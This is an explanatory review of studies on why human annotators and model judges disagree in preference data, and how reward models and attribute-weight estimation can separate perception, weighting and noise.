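AUROC measures the chance that a method ranks a random split pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, and guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models, with a small lead treated as a sign of a split, scored only 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2. The best distributional models scored 0.615 and 0.648, a gain of about 0.16 on each. On MultiPref, they predicted winners as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, the five-score model was slightly less accurate (65.9% against 67.8%). An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest, and a developer who used such a model to select split pairs would make many mistakes.

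These results give some evidence that splits are more than noise around a shared score. If annotators shared a single set of scores, they would split most often on pairs of nearly equal responses. The reward models detect near-equality to some extent, since they are less confident on pairs that most annotators called a tie, but they are not much less confident on split pairs.

The definition of a split explains part of this, since it leaves out pairs on which nobody had a strong preference. The models' leads are also rough measures of quality, because they predict only about two thirds of votes. Carelessness is another possible explanation, since it can split a pair however large the lead. But if carelessness were spread evenly over all pairs, no model could predict splits from the text, and the distributional models do so better than chance. Arbitrary votes could still explain the result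 if they are more common on some kinds of prompt.

Language models acting as judges are no better at recognising when annotators disagree. One chose a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators were split and 73.1% of those where they agreed. This matters when a developer relies on such a judge to find a response that suits both sides. On underspecified prompts, the judge scored responses that covered several readings 8.5 out of 10 on average, but clarifying questions 6.9.

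The researchers also used the five-score model to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on a language model as judge. They found disagreements over whether to comply in 21 of them, and the judge favoured compliance every time.

### When the same annotator gives different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators have no preference to report. They borrow two concepts from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no opinion. A constructed preference is a judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the occasion.

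Some annotators contradicted themselves in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were. When one annotator rated two items with very similar prompts, a difference of 15 points or more counted as inconsistent. This happened in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

These figures are poor estimates of how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 PRISM cases, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, and an annotator has good reason to rate different responses differently. A robustness check in the same paper found a PRISM rate of 55% across 43,933 cases with similar prompts, so the rate depends heavily on which cases are included.

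Four of the seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms differed in ways that Ghafouri and colleagues expected to matter, such as how graphic a request was. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 ratings on these pairs differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction, yet such differences count towards the 240.

Cases where the ratings should have matched are better evidence. Three PluriHarms pairs contained the same request in different words, and an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved the same response from the same model, with ratings 35 points apart on average. One annotator rated a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

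Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or inattention and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings. This result partly follows from the method, because the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They also picked the 44 cases because the ratings differed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often people repeat a rating. Ratings can also change without changing the vote, since an annotator who is more generous on one day may rate both A and B higher and still prefer A.

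Unstable ratings could still bias the result. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. When the researchers drew five annotators per prompt, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. An annotator who separates mild from serious privacy violations would also look inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing the less consistent annotators would improve a reward model.

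*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators recognise their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of responses and then explained each choice. On 200 occasions, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. The annotators failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response.

Because the page displayed a single response, people had to remember the text to notice the swap. They readily justified a choice they had not made, but they might have made their original choice again if they had seen both responses. In another experiment, Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A reward model's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the votes are stable.

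### How much noise the split rates allow

Direct repeats of pairwise votes are more relevant, but they are scarce. Participants in the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points if the comparisons were independent, but it is probably wider because each person contributed several.

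Some of the other 24 answers may have been ties rather than reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". Ties made up 18% of the judgments retained in the main study. If they were equally common in the retest, about 14 of the 24 changed answers were ties and about 10 were reversals.

If annotators differed only through noise, two people would contradict each other as often as one person contradicts their own earlier vote. Leaving ties aside, that is 16% of the time if there were 10 reversals and 32% if there were 24. Three annotators would then split on 25% to 48% of pairs, and four on roughly 31% to 59%. The observed split rates are 24% in HelpSteer2, where most pairs had three annotators, and 39% in MultiPref, where all had four.

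The comparison is rough because the retest involved different people, judging answers to their own questions. The calculation also leaves out ties and includes splits between slight preferences, so it overstates how many splits noise would produce under the definition in *Diverging Preferences*. Even so, a realistic amount of noise could produce a large part of the observed splits. The 39% and 24% therefore can't be read as rates of lasting disagreement, even if a researcher can name a cause for every split.

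Annotators can also disagree with each other while each judges consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Their agreement on overall similarity was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37), but when they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. That is a lenient standard, since two random ratings would meet it 52% of the time, and the annotators were judging similarity rather than preference. Still, low agreement combined with stable individual ratings would point to lasting disagreement if it appeared in preference data.

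Some of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 is probably persistent. When annotators split on a pair, reward models do not give the two responses similar scores, and distributional models can partly predict these splits from the text. However, Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights gave no reliable improvement on PRISM and Community Alignment, though such weights should have helped if annotators had stable differences in taste. These results don't show how much of the disagreement is persistent.

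Repeated votes by the same person would show how much disagreement is more than noise, through the covariance τ. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets rarely ask the same person about the same output twice. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. MultiPref has about 40,000 votes, so 5% would be 2,000 repeats, enough to estimate the average τ closely if they covered different pairs. But each annotator would repeat only about ten pairs, fewer than the 15 to 20 that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for judging an individual's consistency.

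## Do annotators see different qualities or weigh the same qualities differently?

Repeated votes can show that a disagreement lasts, but not whether annotators disagree about what the responses contain or about which qualities they want. In the earlier example, both annotators read A and B the same way and only their attribute weights differ. Suppose instead that annotator 2 has the same weights as annotator 1, 1 for detail and 0.1 for layout, but believes the figures in A are wrong and so gives A 0 for detail instead of 3. A's total is then 0.1 and B's is 1.3, so annotator 2 picks B 77% of the time.

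Response C repeats A's figures, so annotator 2 gives it 0 for detail as well. C's total is 0.3, and annotator 2 picks it over B only 27% of the time. A developer with votes on B and C would mistake this case for case 2, where annotator 2 dislikes detail. But if a source convinced annotator 2 that the figures were right, C's total would rise to 3.3, and annotator 2 would pick it over B 88% of the time.

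Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about how often annotators split because they see different qualities rather than weigh the same qualities differently. Cao and colleagues found that judges who choose different winners still mostly agree on the attributes, which suggests that they weigh them differently. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' votes almost always follow their own scores for separate qualities but often contradict other people's scores, which suggests that they see the qualities differently.

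### Model judges that agree on attributes but not on winners

Cao and colleagues gave 21 language models 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each model chose an overall winner and, in separate requests, compared the responses on 87 attributes. For each attribute, such as detail, humour or factual accuracy, the model chose which response had more of it, not which was better. The models answered each question twice, with the responses in reverse order the second time.

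The two smallest models chose whichever response came second about 80% of the time, so the main comparison excludes them. Among the other 19, pairs of models that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons, and pairs that chose different winners agreed on 85.9%. Random answers would agree half the time.

These figures count an attribute only when each judge named the same response in both orders. When the judges chose different winners, that leaves 22% of the comparisons. The filter removes unstable answers about attributes but not unstable votes, because the models chose the overall winner in only one order. With a single answer to each attribute question, judges agreed on 76.5% of attributes and 76.7% of winners, so agreement is no longer higher on attributes. If "no stable difference" counts as an answer, they agreed less on attributes than on winners (Cohen's kappa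 of 0.425 against 0.491). The judges therefore mostly agree on an attribute when both find a clear difference, but they agree less about whether the difference is clear.

Agreement also varies widely between attributes. The table gives results for all 21 judges, along with the size of each attribute's estimated weight in predicting the judges' winners.

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Size of weight (average attribute = 1) |
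|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 94.4% | 92.5% | 0.6 |
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 0.8 |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% | 5.4 |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 70.1% | 1.6 |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% | 3.0 |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% | 3.9 |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 1.2 |

Judges that choose different winners often disagree about which answer is correct. Their agreement on correctness is 26 percentage points lower than that of judges that choose the same winner, while agreement on detail and verbosity is nearly the same in both cases. If judges saw the same qualities and only weighed them differently, agreement on an attribute would not depend on whether they chose the same winner. Correctness is also one of the attributes that matter most to the overall choice. When winners differ, agreement averages 87.1% on the quarter of attributes with the smallest weights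 and 76.8% on the quarter with the largest.

Difficult pairs could lower agreement on both attributes and winners. As a rough check, Cao and colleagues looked at pairs where both judges disagreed with the dataset's label, and attribute agreement was still 90.9%. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain all of the drop.

### Do the judges' weights differ?

Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights with a logistic model that predicts the judge's chosen winners from its attribute answers. Estimates from separate halves of the data were very similar for the same judge, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. Simulated judges with identical weights reached 0.94, so estimation error does not account for the low correlation between real judges. For example, one of Google's Gemma models gave more weight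 to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

The judges' weights still differed when the researchers replaced each judge's attribute answers with the majority's and refitted the model. The refitted model predicted 82.0% of the judges' choices, compared with 82.2% for the model based on their own answers. Judges' own perceptions therefore barely improved the predictions, although the majority's answers may have an advantage because they fill gaps where a single judge's answer changed with the order.

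Another test suggests the opposite. Replacing only a judge's attribute answers with another judge's lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.9%, while replacing only its weights lowered accuracy to 79.9%. Cao and colleagues warn that the two substitutions differ in size, so the test cannot show whether perception or weighting is the larger cause of disagreement.

The most direct evidence that judges weigh the same qualities differently comes from response pairs on which two judges gave stable answers about at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. They still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Different weights would explain this, but so would an attribute missing from the shared answers, disagreement about how much better one response was on an attribute, or sensitivity to the order of the responses. Leaving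 out the two models that favoured the second response lowers the 14.5% to about 12%.

Individual weights can also mislead. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that a weighted sum can get the importance of two criteria wrong when evaluators do not add them up. Suppose a reviewer accepts a paper only if it is both novel and sound. Of five papers, one is both, three are only novel and one is only sound. A weighted sum fitted to the reviewer's decisions, without a constant term, gives novelty a weight of 0.14 and soundness 0.43, although the reviewer treats them identically. The imbalance comes from the sample of papers. A larger weight therefore need not show that a judge cares more about a quality. This does not undermine the finding that the model judges differ, because judges with identical preferences would get almost the same misleading weights from the same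 pairs and attribute answers.

### Changing the weights without changing the perceptions

If weights explain much of the disagreement, changing them should bring a judge closer to a given set of labels. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute answers fixed and learned new weights from three quarters of each dataset's labels. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

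Part of this gain came from one unusual dataset, RM-Bench, which tests reward models. The pairs used from it always set a plain correct response against a more elaborate incorrect one, so a judge can do well by penalising length and formatting. Average agreement on these pairs rose from 65% to 94%. The average gain over the other 16 datasets was 4.0 percentage points.

The datasets' labels favour different qualities, a difference that new weights should help with. Choosing the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another. New weights also need few labels. With 256 labels per dataset, they were more accurate than fine-tuning for all four judges tested, though fine-tuning did better for three of the four when it could use all the training labels.

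With new weights, average agreement fell from 73.2% to 70.9% on JudgeBench, which includes comparisons that depend on correctness. For Kimi K3, the strongest judge on that dataset, it fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Changing the weights cannot correct a judge's mistake about which answer is right. However, JudgeBench had only 463 training pairs for 87 weights, so poor estimates may also explain the drop.

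### When criteria decide and when they don't

Pan and colleagues ask when scores on separate criteria are enough to determine a winner. They define the utility difference as option A's weighted total minus option B's. Often nobody has stated exact weights, but a range of weights is acceptable, so the utility difference also has a range, from its lowest to its highest value across those weights. If the whole range is above zero, A wins under any acceptable weights. If the range extends to both sides of zero, the scores alone do not determine a winner.

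The torn annotator described earlier, who accepts any weights from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3), is an example. Over that range, the utility difference between A and B runs from −0.8 to 0.8, so neither is consistently better, but C's utility is always 0.6 to 1.4 higher than B's.

The strict Pareto rule is the most cautious version because it allows any positive weights. A response wins only if it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each response is ahead on something, or if they are equal on everything, neither wins. The rule assumes that nobody has a negative weight. In case 2, annotator 2 would contradict the rule by choosing B over C.

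Pan and colleagues applied this rule to MultiPref, where four annotators compared each pair overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They selected 80 annotators with enough judgments and examined 2,707 votes for which the rule gave a winner both from the annotator's own scores and from the average scores of the other three. These votes contradicted the annotator's own scores 16 times (0.6%) and the others' average 780 times (28.8%).

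Averaging the peers' scores did not cause this gap. It could have, because when two peers see no difference and one sees a small one, their average shows a small lead, which the rule treats as decisive. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the scores of a single peer, chosen without regard to that person's answers. On 2,175 votes that could be compared in all three ways, the vote contradicted the annotator's own scores 0.55% of the time, the single peer's scores 29.9% of the time and the average of three peers 27.1% of the time. Of the 80 annotators, 73 contradicted their own scores less often than their peers', and none contradicted their own more often.

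### What the substitution test can exclude

If annotators gave the same scores and differed only in their weights, substituting a peer's scores would make no difference. The test therefore rules out different weights on shared scores as the main explanation for these 2,707 votes. But the strict Pareto rule leaves out pairs on which the criteria conflict, the only pairs where different positive weights could change the winner. Cao and colleagues' filter has the opposite effect, because it removes attribute comparisons on which a judge was unsure, where perceptions are more likely to differ. Each study's choice of data therefore favours its own explanation.

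Pan and colleagues leave out few pairs. The 80 annotators cast 3,515 votes for a clear winner in the test period, and for 3,269 of them (93%), applying the rule to the annotator's own scores was enough to determine a winner. If the scores are taken at face value, different weights on the three criteria could matter in at most 7% of the votes.

Annotators' scores for individual qualities may be misleading because of the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities. An annotator who has decided that A is better may rate it more helpful, more truthful and less harmful to match. Annotators' scores would then nearly always agree with their own votes, and a peer's scores would contradict those votes about as often as the peer's vote did. The same pattern would appear if annotators really saw different things, so the substitution test cannot distinguish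 the two explanations.

The 93% doesn't prove a halo effect either, because many pairs may differ only in helpfulness, with both responses equally truthful and harmless, so the criteria can't conflict. HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and overall, has a similar pattern. Pan and colleagues found that participants' own scores satisfied the strict Pareto rule on 84% of votes for a clear winner, and that 0.9% of those votes went against the scores. A better test would have one group only score the criteria and another only choose winners.

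Noise could also explain much of the gap. An annotator scores a pair and votes on it in the same task, so misreading a sentence affects both the scores and the vote, but not a peer's scores. The retest in the previous section suggested that, excluding ties, one person reverses an earlier vote 16% to 32% of the time. The 28.8% falls within that range, so much of the gap could reflect inconsistent judgment rather than lasting differences in perception. Scores from the same annotator on another day would show how much.

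### Does the wording of the attributes explain the contrast?

Part of the contrast between the studies comes from their questions. Counting can almost settle whether one response has more detail than another. But "more helpful" means nearly the same as "better", so people who disagree about which response is better will naturally disagree about which is more helpful. The model judges' answers fit this explanation. When they chose different winners, they agreed on 88% of comparisons about information, such as detail and breadth, but 72% of those about correctness. Their agreement on the factual attributes was 64% to 66%, which looks much more like that of the MultiPref annotators.

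Breadth alone doesn't explain the difference, because harmfulness is a broad attribute and the models agreed about it 91.5% of the time. But that figure covers only the 5% of comparisons in which both judges gave stable answers, so it mostly reflects cases where one response was plainly more harmful.

Cao and colleagues also had seven people judge 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. The raters agreed on 57.6% of overall comparisons and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. They chose a winner before answering the attribute questions, so a halo effect is possible. But a halo effect should have made raters who chose different winners disagree about attributes, and those raters still agreed on 89.9% of attribute comparisons.

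The high agreement is more likely due to the researchers picking pairs whose differences were easy to inspect and asking about only two or three selected attributes per pair. The result shows that people can describe two responses the same way and still want different things. The researchers don't present it as an estimate of how common this is, so it can't be used as an alternative to the 28.8% estimate.

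### Do model judges see what people see?

The large numbers in Cao and colleagues' study come from language models, which may resemble each other more than they resemble people. Pan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol to compare 120 MultiPref pairs on the same three criteria the annotators used. For each criterion, it could pick either response or rate them equal, and its answers matched a randomly chosen annotator's about 64% of the time.

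Even a model that follows instructions perfectly can reach a different verdict from human annotators if it scores the responses differently. On 23 MultiPref pairs, all four annotators agreed on which response was better on each criterion, and some criteria favored one response while others favored the other. The researchers told GPT-6.1-sol to apply the strict Pareto rule, which gives no winner when criteria conflict. It still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers, each time applying the rule correctly to its own scores, which contained no conflict. Agreement among model judges is therefore weak evidence that human annotators would see the same qualities.

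Models can also choose a winner when the scores they are given do not determine one. To rule out errors of perception, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. A program checks each response on five criteria, including correctness, completeness and concision. In the main test, six models received only the results of these checks, with instructions to name no winner when the criteria conflicted and not to use majority voting. The models handled every pair without a conflict correctly, but on 1,345 pairs with a conflict they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time.

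Many of these choices depended on the order in which the responses appeared. GLM-4-9B, the worst performer, chose whichever response came first in both orders on 766 of the conflicts. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same when the order changed, and all of them followed the majority of the criteria despite the instruction. Three models with step-by-step reasoning switched on had only 2 violations in 9,720 judgments.

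A model cannot work out by reasoning how to weigh criteria against each other if nobody has stated the trade-off. When GPT-6.1-sol read the actual responses and had no rule for resolving conflicts between criteria, it named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations. It did so in 5% of cases where each response was ahead on one criterion, 66% where one response led by two criteria to one, and 96% where it led by four to one. In 119 of the 176 cases, its answer included no reason for ranking some criteria above others. A developer who trains on such votes gets a weighting that may be little more than a count of the criteria on which each response is ahead.

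This makes the weights that Cao and colleagues estimated harder to interpret. The weights are stable, so they do describe how the models behave. But a model that counts criteria or favours one position would also have stable weights, and these would not reflect values in the way a person's might.

### People who give the same scores and choose differently

MultiPref contains some evidence that people weigh the same qualities differently. All four annotators saw the same conflict on 23 pairs, and seven of those pairs had votes for both responses. In four of the seven, annotators who gave identical scores, including the strength of each difference, still chose different winners. Pan and colleagues also examined 50 pairs on which all four annotators agreed that one response satisfied the strict Pareto rule or that the two were equal on every criterion. None of these had votes for both responses.

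Different weights would produce this pattern, since weights matter only when criteria conflict. But 23 pairs is a small number, and the researchers had deliberately included many conflicts in the sample that contained these pairs. Some of the seven splits may also have occurred because an annotator was responding to a quality outside the three criteria, such as length, or because the conflicting criteria nearly cancelled out for an annotator.

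Kitch and Shah studied a much larger sample, 27,857 human peer reviews from 2024 for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They looked for the function that best predicted a reviewer's overall rating of a paper from the reviewer's scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, requiring only that a higher score never lowered the predicted rating. Even with the best function, the mean squared error was 1.25, so the actual rating typically differed from the predicted one by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. When GPT-4o reviewed the same papers, the typical difference was about 0.6 points.

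In the 75,859 reviews for 2026, raising one score by a point added about 0.4 to a paper's rating when its other scores were low and about 1.2 when they were high, so the reviewers were not using a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if every reviewer combined the scores in the same way. The scores have only four levels, so reviewers who gave the same scores may still have judged their papers to be slightly better or worse. The result also doesn't show how often two reviewers of the same paper agree on its soundness. Still, it shows more room for individual weighting than the 7% in MultiPref suggests.

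In HUMAINE, people rarely voted against most of their own scores. In 723 votes for a clear winner, three criteria favoured one response and the fourth favoured the other. People sided with the single criterion in 28 of these votes (3.9%). They did so in 14 of 225 votes (6.2%) when that criterion was trust, ethics and safety, and in 14 of 498 (2.8%) when it was one of the other three. Some people may give safety extra weight, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

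### Checking facts before modelling values

The distinction matters to developers because evidence can settle some disagreements about perception. If two annotators disagree about whether A or B is better, and also about which one is accurate, fitting separate weights for each person would treat a factual mistake as a matter of taste. A personalised model might then keep giving the mistaken annotator the wrong answer. It makes more sense to check the disputed claim first, show both annotators the result and ask them to vote again.

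Nobody knows how many splits would disappear if annotators voted again after a fact was corrected. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues tried this. *Diverging Preferences* listed errors in a response among the causes of splits, and the model judges' disagreements about correctness suggest that the problem is not limited to a few careless annotators.

Evidence will not settle every difference in perception. Two annotators can disagree about which response is clearer because they know different amounts about the subject, and each may be right about what is clear to them. A fact-check would not resolve their disagreement, but a rewrite that explains the difficult terms might suit both.

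The wording and order of the questions also affect what a developer can learn. Answers to "Which response gives more figures?" are less likely to reflect an annotator's overall impression than answers to "Which response is more helpful?" Annotators can't adjust their scores to justify a vote if they score the responses before voting or never vote. When annotators agree on these descriptions and on the facts but still choose different winners, it is worth estimating how each of them weighs the attributes.

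## How can attribute scores separate indifference to a quality from dislike of it?

Two annotators can agree on how detailed and how well laid out each response is and still choose different winners, because they weight those qualities differently. Whether a developer can estimate the weights depends on which pairs the annotators compare. Response A leads B on detail by as much as it trails on layout, so the developer can use votes on this pair to estimate only how far the weight on layout exceeds the weight on detail (0.9 for annotator 2). The weight on detail could still be positive, zero or negative, however many votes the developer collects. All four annotators in the table vote the same way on A and B.

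| Weights (detail, layout) | Picks A (3, 1) over B (1, 3) | Picks (3, 2) over (1, 2) | Picks (2, 3) over (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1.5) | 14% | 77% | 95% |
| (0.1, 1), annotator 2 in case 1 | 14% | 55% | 88% |
| (−0.4, 0.5) | 14% | 31% | 73% |
| (−0.9, 0), annotator 2 in case 2 | 14% | 14% | 50% |

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Responses (3, 2) and (1, 2) have the same layout score, so the lead is twice the weight on detail. An annotator who picks the more detailed response well over half the time likes detail, one who picks it well under half the time dislikes it, and one who picks it close to half the time hardly cares. Annotator 2's percentages are the same as for C against B, but a developer can write a probe pair like this one without first producing a response as good as C.

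Probe pairs also test whether an annotator's weights are fixed. If they are, A's lead over B equals the lead in the detail pair minus the lead in the layout pair. Votes on A and B that contradict this prediction suggest that the value of one attribute depends on another. For example, a reader may want headings only in long answers. Weights can also vary with the prompt. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that length counted for more in PRISM ratings when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial.

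With more attributes, the condition from Chidambaram and colleagues applies: the pairs' attribute differences must span the space, meaning that they point in as many independent directions as there are attributes. Write d for the list of differences in one pair. Two sets of weights w and w′ predict the same votes on that pair exactly when

(w − w′) · d = 0.

If the differences span the space, only w = w′ satisfies this for every pair. Determining one attribute's weight only requires that the differences combine into one that involves that attribute alone. For example, A and B differ by (2, −2), and (3, 3) and (1, 1) differ by (2, 2). Neither difference isolates detail, but their sum, (4, 0), does.

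When the differences do not span the space, a statistical method may still return an estimate for every weight. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a user's weights with Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution over weights and updates it with each vote. The paper proves that votes provide no direct information about directions outside the span, where the estimate depends on the prior. One of its tasks, summarising radiology reports, has 29 attributes. The weights must add up to 1, so they can vary in 28 directions, and ten votes can provide direct information about at most ten of these.

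Their intervals were still well calibrated. In simulations, the 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after 10 votes and 89.2% after 25. But the simulated users' weights came from the same prior that the method assumed. Even with the right coverage, an interval can be too wide to show whether someone cares about an attribute.

### Changing several attributes at once

Conjoint designs vary several attributes at once, in combinations that let a regression separate their effects. The study of Ethiopian health workers' job choices has this general kind of design.

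Varying both attributes within a pair can reduce the number of votes needed. Suppose an annotator's weights are both near zero and a developer can collect n votes. If half the votes go to the detail pair and half to the layout pair in the table, the variance of each estimated weight is about 2/n. If half go to the pair A and B and half to the pair (3, 3) and (1, 1), the variance is about 1/n, because every vote gives information about both attributes.

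The saving shrinks, and can reverse, when preferences are strong. An annotator who likes both attributes will pick (3, 3) over (1, 1) almost every time, so each vote adds little information. The calculation also assumes that people judge several changes as reliably as one, which becomes less plausible as the number of changes grows. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) adapts the statistical theory of optimal design to compute how often to ask each possible question so that the answers are as informative as possible about the preference model.

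### From votes to signs

A developer could use these ideas as follows.

1. Choose attributes that describe a response without praising it, such as the number of examples. Hardly anybody has a negative weight on helpfulness, so its sign says little.
2. Score every response on each attribute, separately from the votes. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) obtains such scores by showing people two situations and asking which one respects a single feature better, with "equal" as a possible answer.
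3. Select pairs whose differences span the attributes, and write single-attribute pairs for those most likely to divide people.
4. Fit the weights for each annotator, or for a group, and allow negative values.
5. Calculate an interval for each weight. An interval entirely below zero indicates dislike, and a narrow one around zero indicates indifference. A wide interval that includes zero means that the developer needs more votes.

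Step 4 is ordinary logistic regression of the votes on the attribute differences. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each participant's comparisons in this way. *FaST* (2025) does something similar with people's choices of one chatbot response from several. It keeps the models that score the attributes frozen and learns only the person's weights.

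The number of votes needed depends on what the developer wants to establish. Suppose the pairs differ by 2 points of detail and the estimate equals the true weight. After 25 votes, the 95% interval for annotator 2 in case 2 runs from about −1.5 to −0.3, which establishes dislike. In case 1 it runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, which could mean mild dislike, indifference or liking. With 100 votes it narrows to about −0.1 to 0.3. A developer who only wants to know whether C is safe to offer needs fewer votes, because they don't have to distinguish liking from indifference. If weights above −0.2 count as harmless, about 45 votes are enough.

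The weights in step 4 must be able to be negative. Shen and colleagues require all weights to be zero or more, which suits their purpose because they mix specialised language models in proportion to the weights. With 100 votes from each simulated user, the mixed models beat an equal mixture in 64% to 92% of decided comparisons, depending on the task. But the same requirement would misrepresent annotator 2 in case 2, who dislikes detail and is indifferent to layout. Without negative weights, the best fit to the votes in the table's first two pairs gives detail a weight of 0 and layout a weight of 0.9. The annotator would appear to care about layout and be indifferent to detail, which is almost exactly case 1.

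Fitting weights for a group needs fewer votes per person but can hide opposition, because opposite weights cancel out. A developer therefore has to estimate both the average weights and how much they vary within the group.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu fitted a regression to the ratings in PRISM, where 1,396 people had rated up to four responses to each of their opening prompts. The regression included twelve features of the text, among them length, lists and refusal phrases. The weight on length averaged 0.23 standard deviations of a person's ratings per standard deviation of length, and it had a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If weights follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, about 9% of participants have a negative weight on length.

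Those people could not be identified from the ratings. Participants had a median of only six conversations, and weights estimated from two halves of one person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02. A simulation with real differences of the estimated size produced similarly low correlations, so the low figure is consistent with stable tastes. Adding personal feature weights to a shared model lowered its accuracy on new pairs by 0.02 percentage points. People in PRISM seem to differ, but each gave too few ratings for a model to learn how, which may help explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from personal weights on that dataset.

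### Reward models with a score for each attribute

Scoring attributes by hand is slow, so developers train reward models to do it. Some of these models use attributes with a known meaning, and others don't. The sign of an annotator's weight on an attribute is useful only if we know what the attribute means. If we know only that annotator 2 has a negative weight on component 14, we can't tell what to write for them.

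**Regression on rated attributes.** The most direct method uses responses that people have rated on several named attributes. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small linear layer, or head, predicts each rating from it. Training minimises the squared error. HelpSteer2 supplies ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a negative weight on the verbosity score is easy to interpret, and developers can compare that weight between annotators.

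Ratings cost much more to collect than votes, though, and models trained only on a small number of ratings perform poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 and averaged its five attribute scores. The model scored 66.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model of the same kind, scored 90.4, but it was trained on about 585,000 rated samples and uses a second network, trained on votes, to set the attribute weights.

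**Ratings and votes together.** Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose training on both at once. They attach a Bradley-Terry head to the same language model and minimise

−log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) + squared error of the attribute scores,

where s is the score from the Bradley-Terry head. The votes and the ratings can come from different responses. Adding 40,000 votes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average attribute score from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench, and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench. In a smaller model, the Bradley-Terry head improved as well, from 64.2 to 71.0. An 8-billion-parameter version with learned attribute weights matched ArmoRM's 90.4 using only 20,000 rated samples.

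These benchmarks test whether the attribute scores together favour the better response, not whether the verbosity score measures verbosity. Training on votes could have improved the average by moving every attribute score closer to overall quality, much as the halo effect does in people's ratings. The paper's theorem supports this possibility, since under its assumptions a high Bradley-Terry score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. A developer should check the verbosity scores against new human ratings before interpreting a negative weight on verbosity.

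Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, derive scores from votes instead of ratings. For each of 550,000 votes, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most, and each direction gives a separate reward score.

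The sign of each component is arbitrary, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Reversing every vote in the dataset would flip all the differences but leave their variation unchanged, so it would produce the same components. Luo and colleagues did not examine the components by hand to see what each one measures, and some probably mix several qualities. With one base model, the same component was the best of the top 100 on both user-friendliness and humour.

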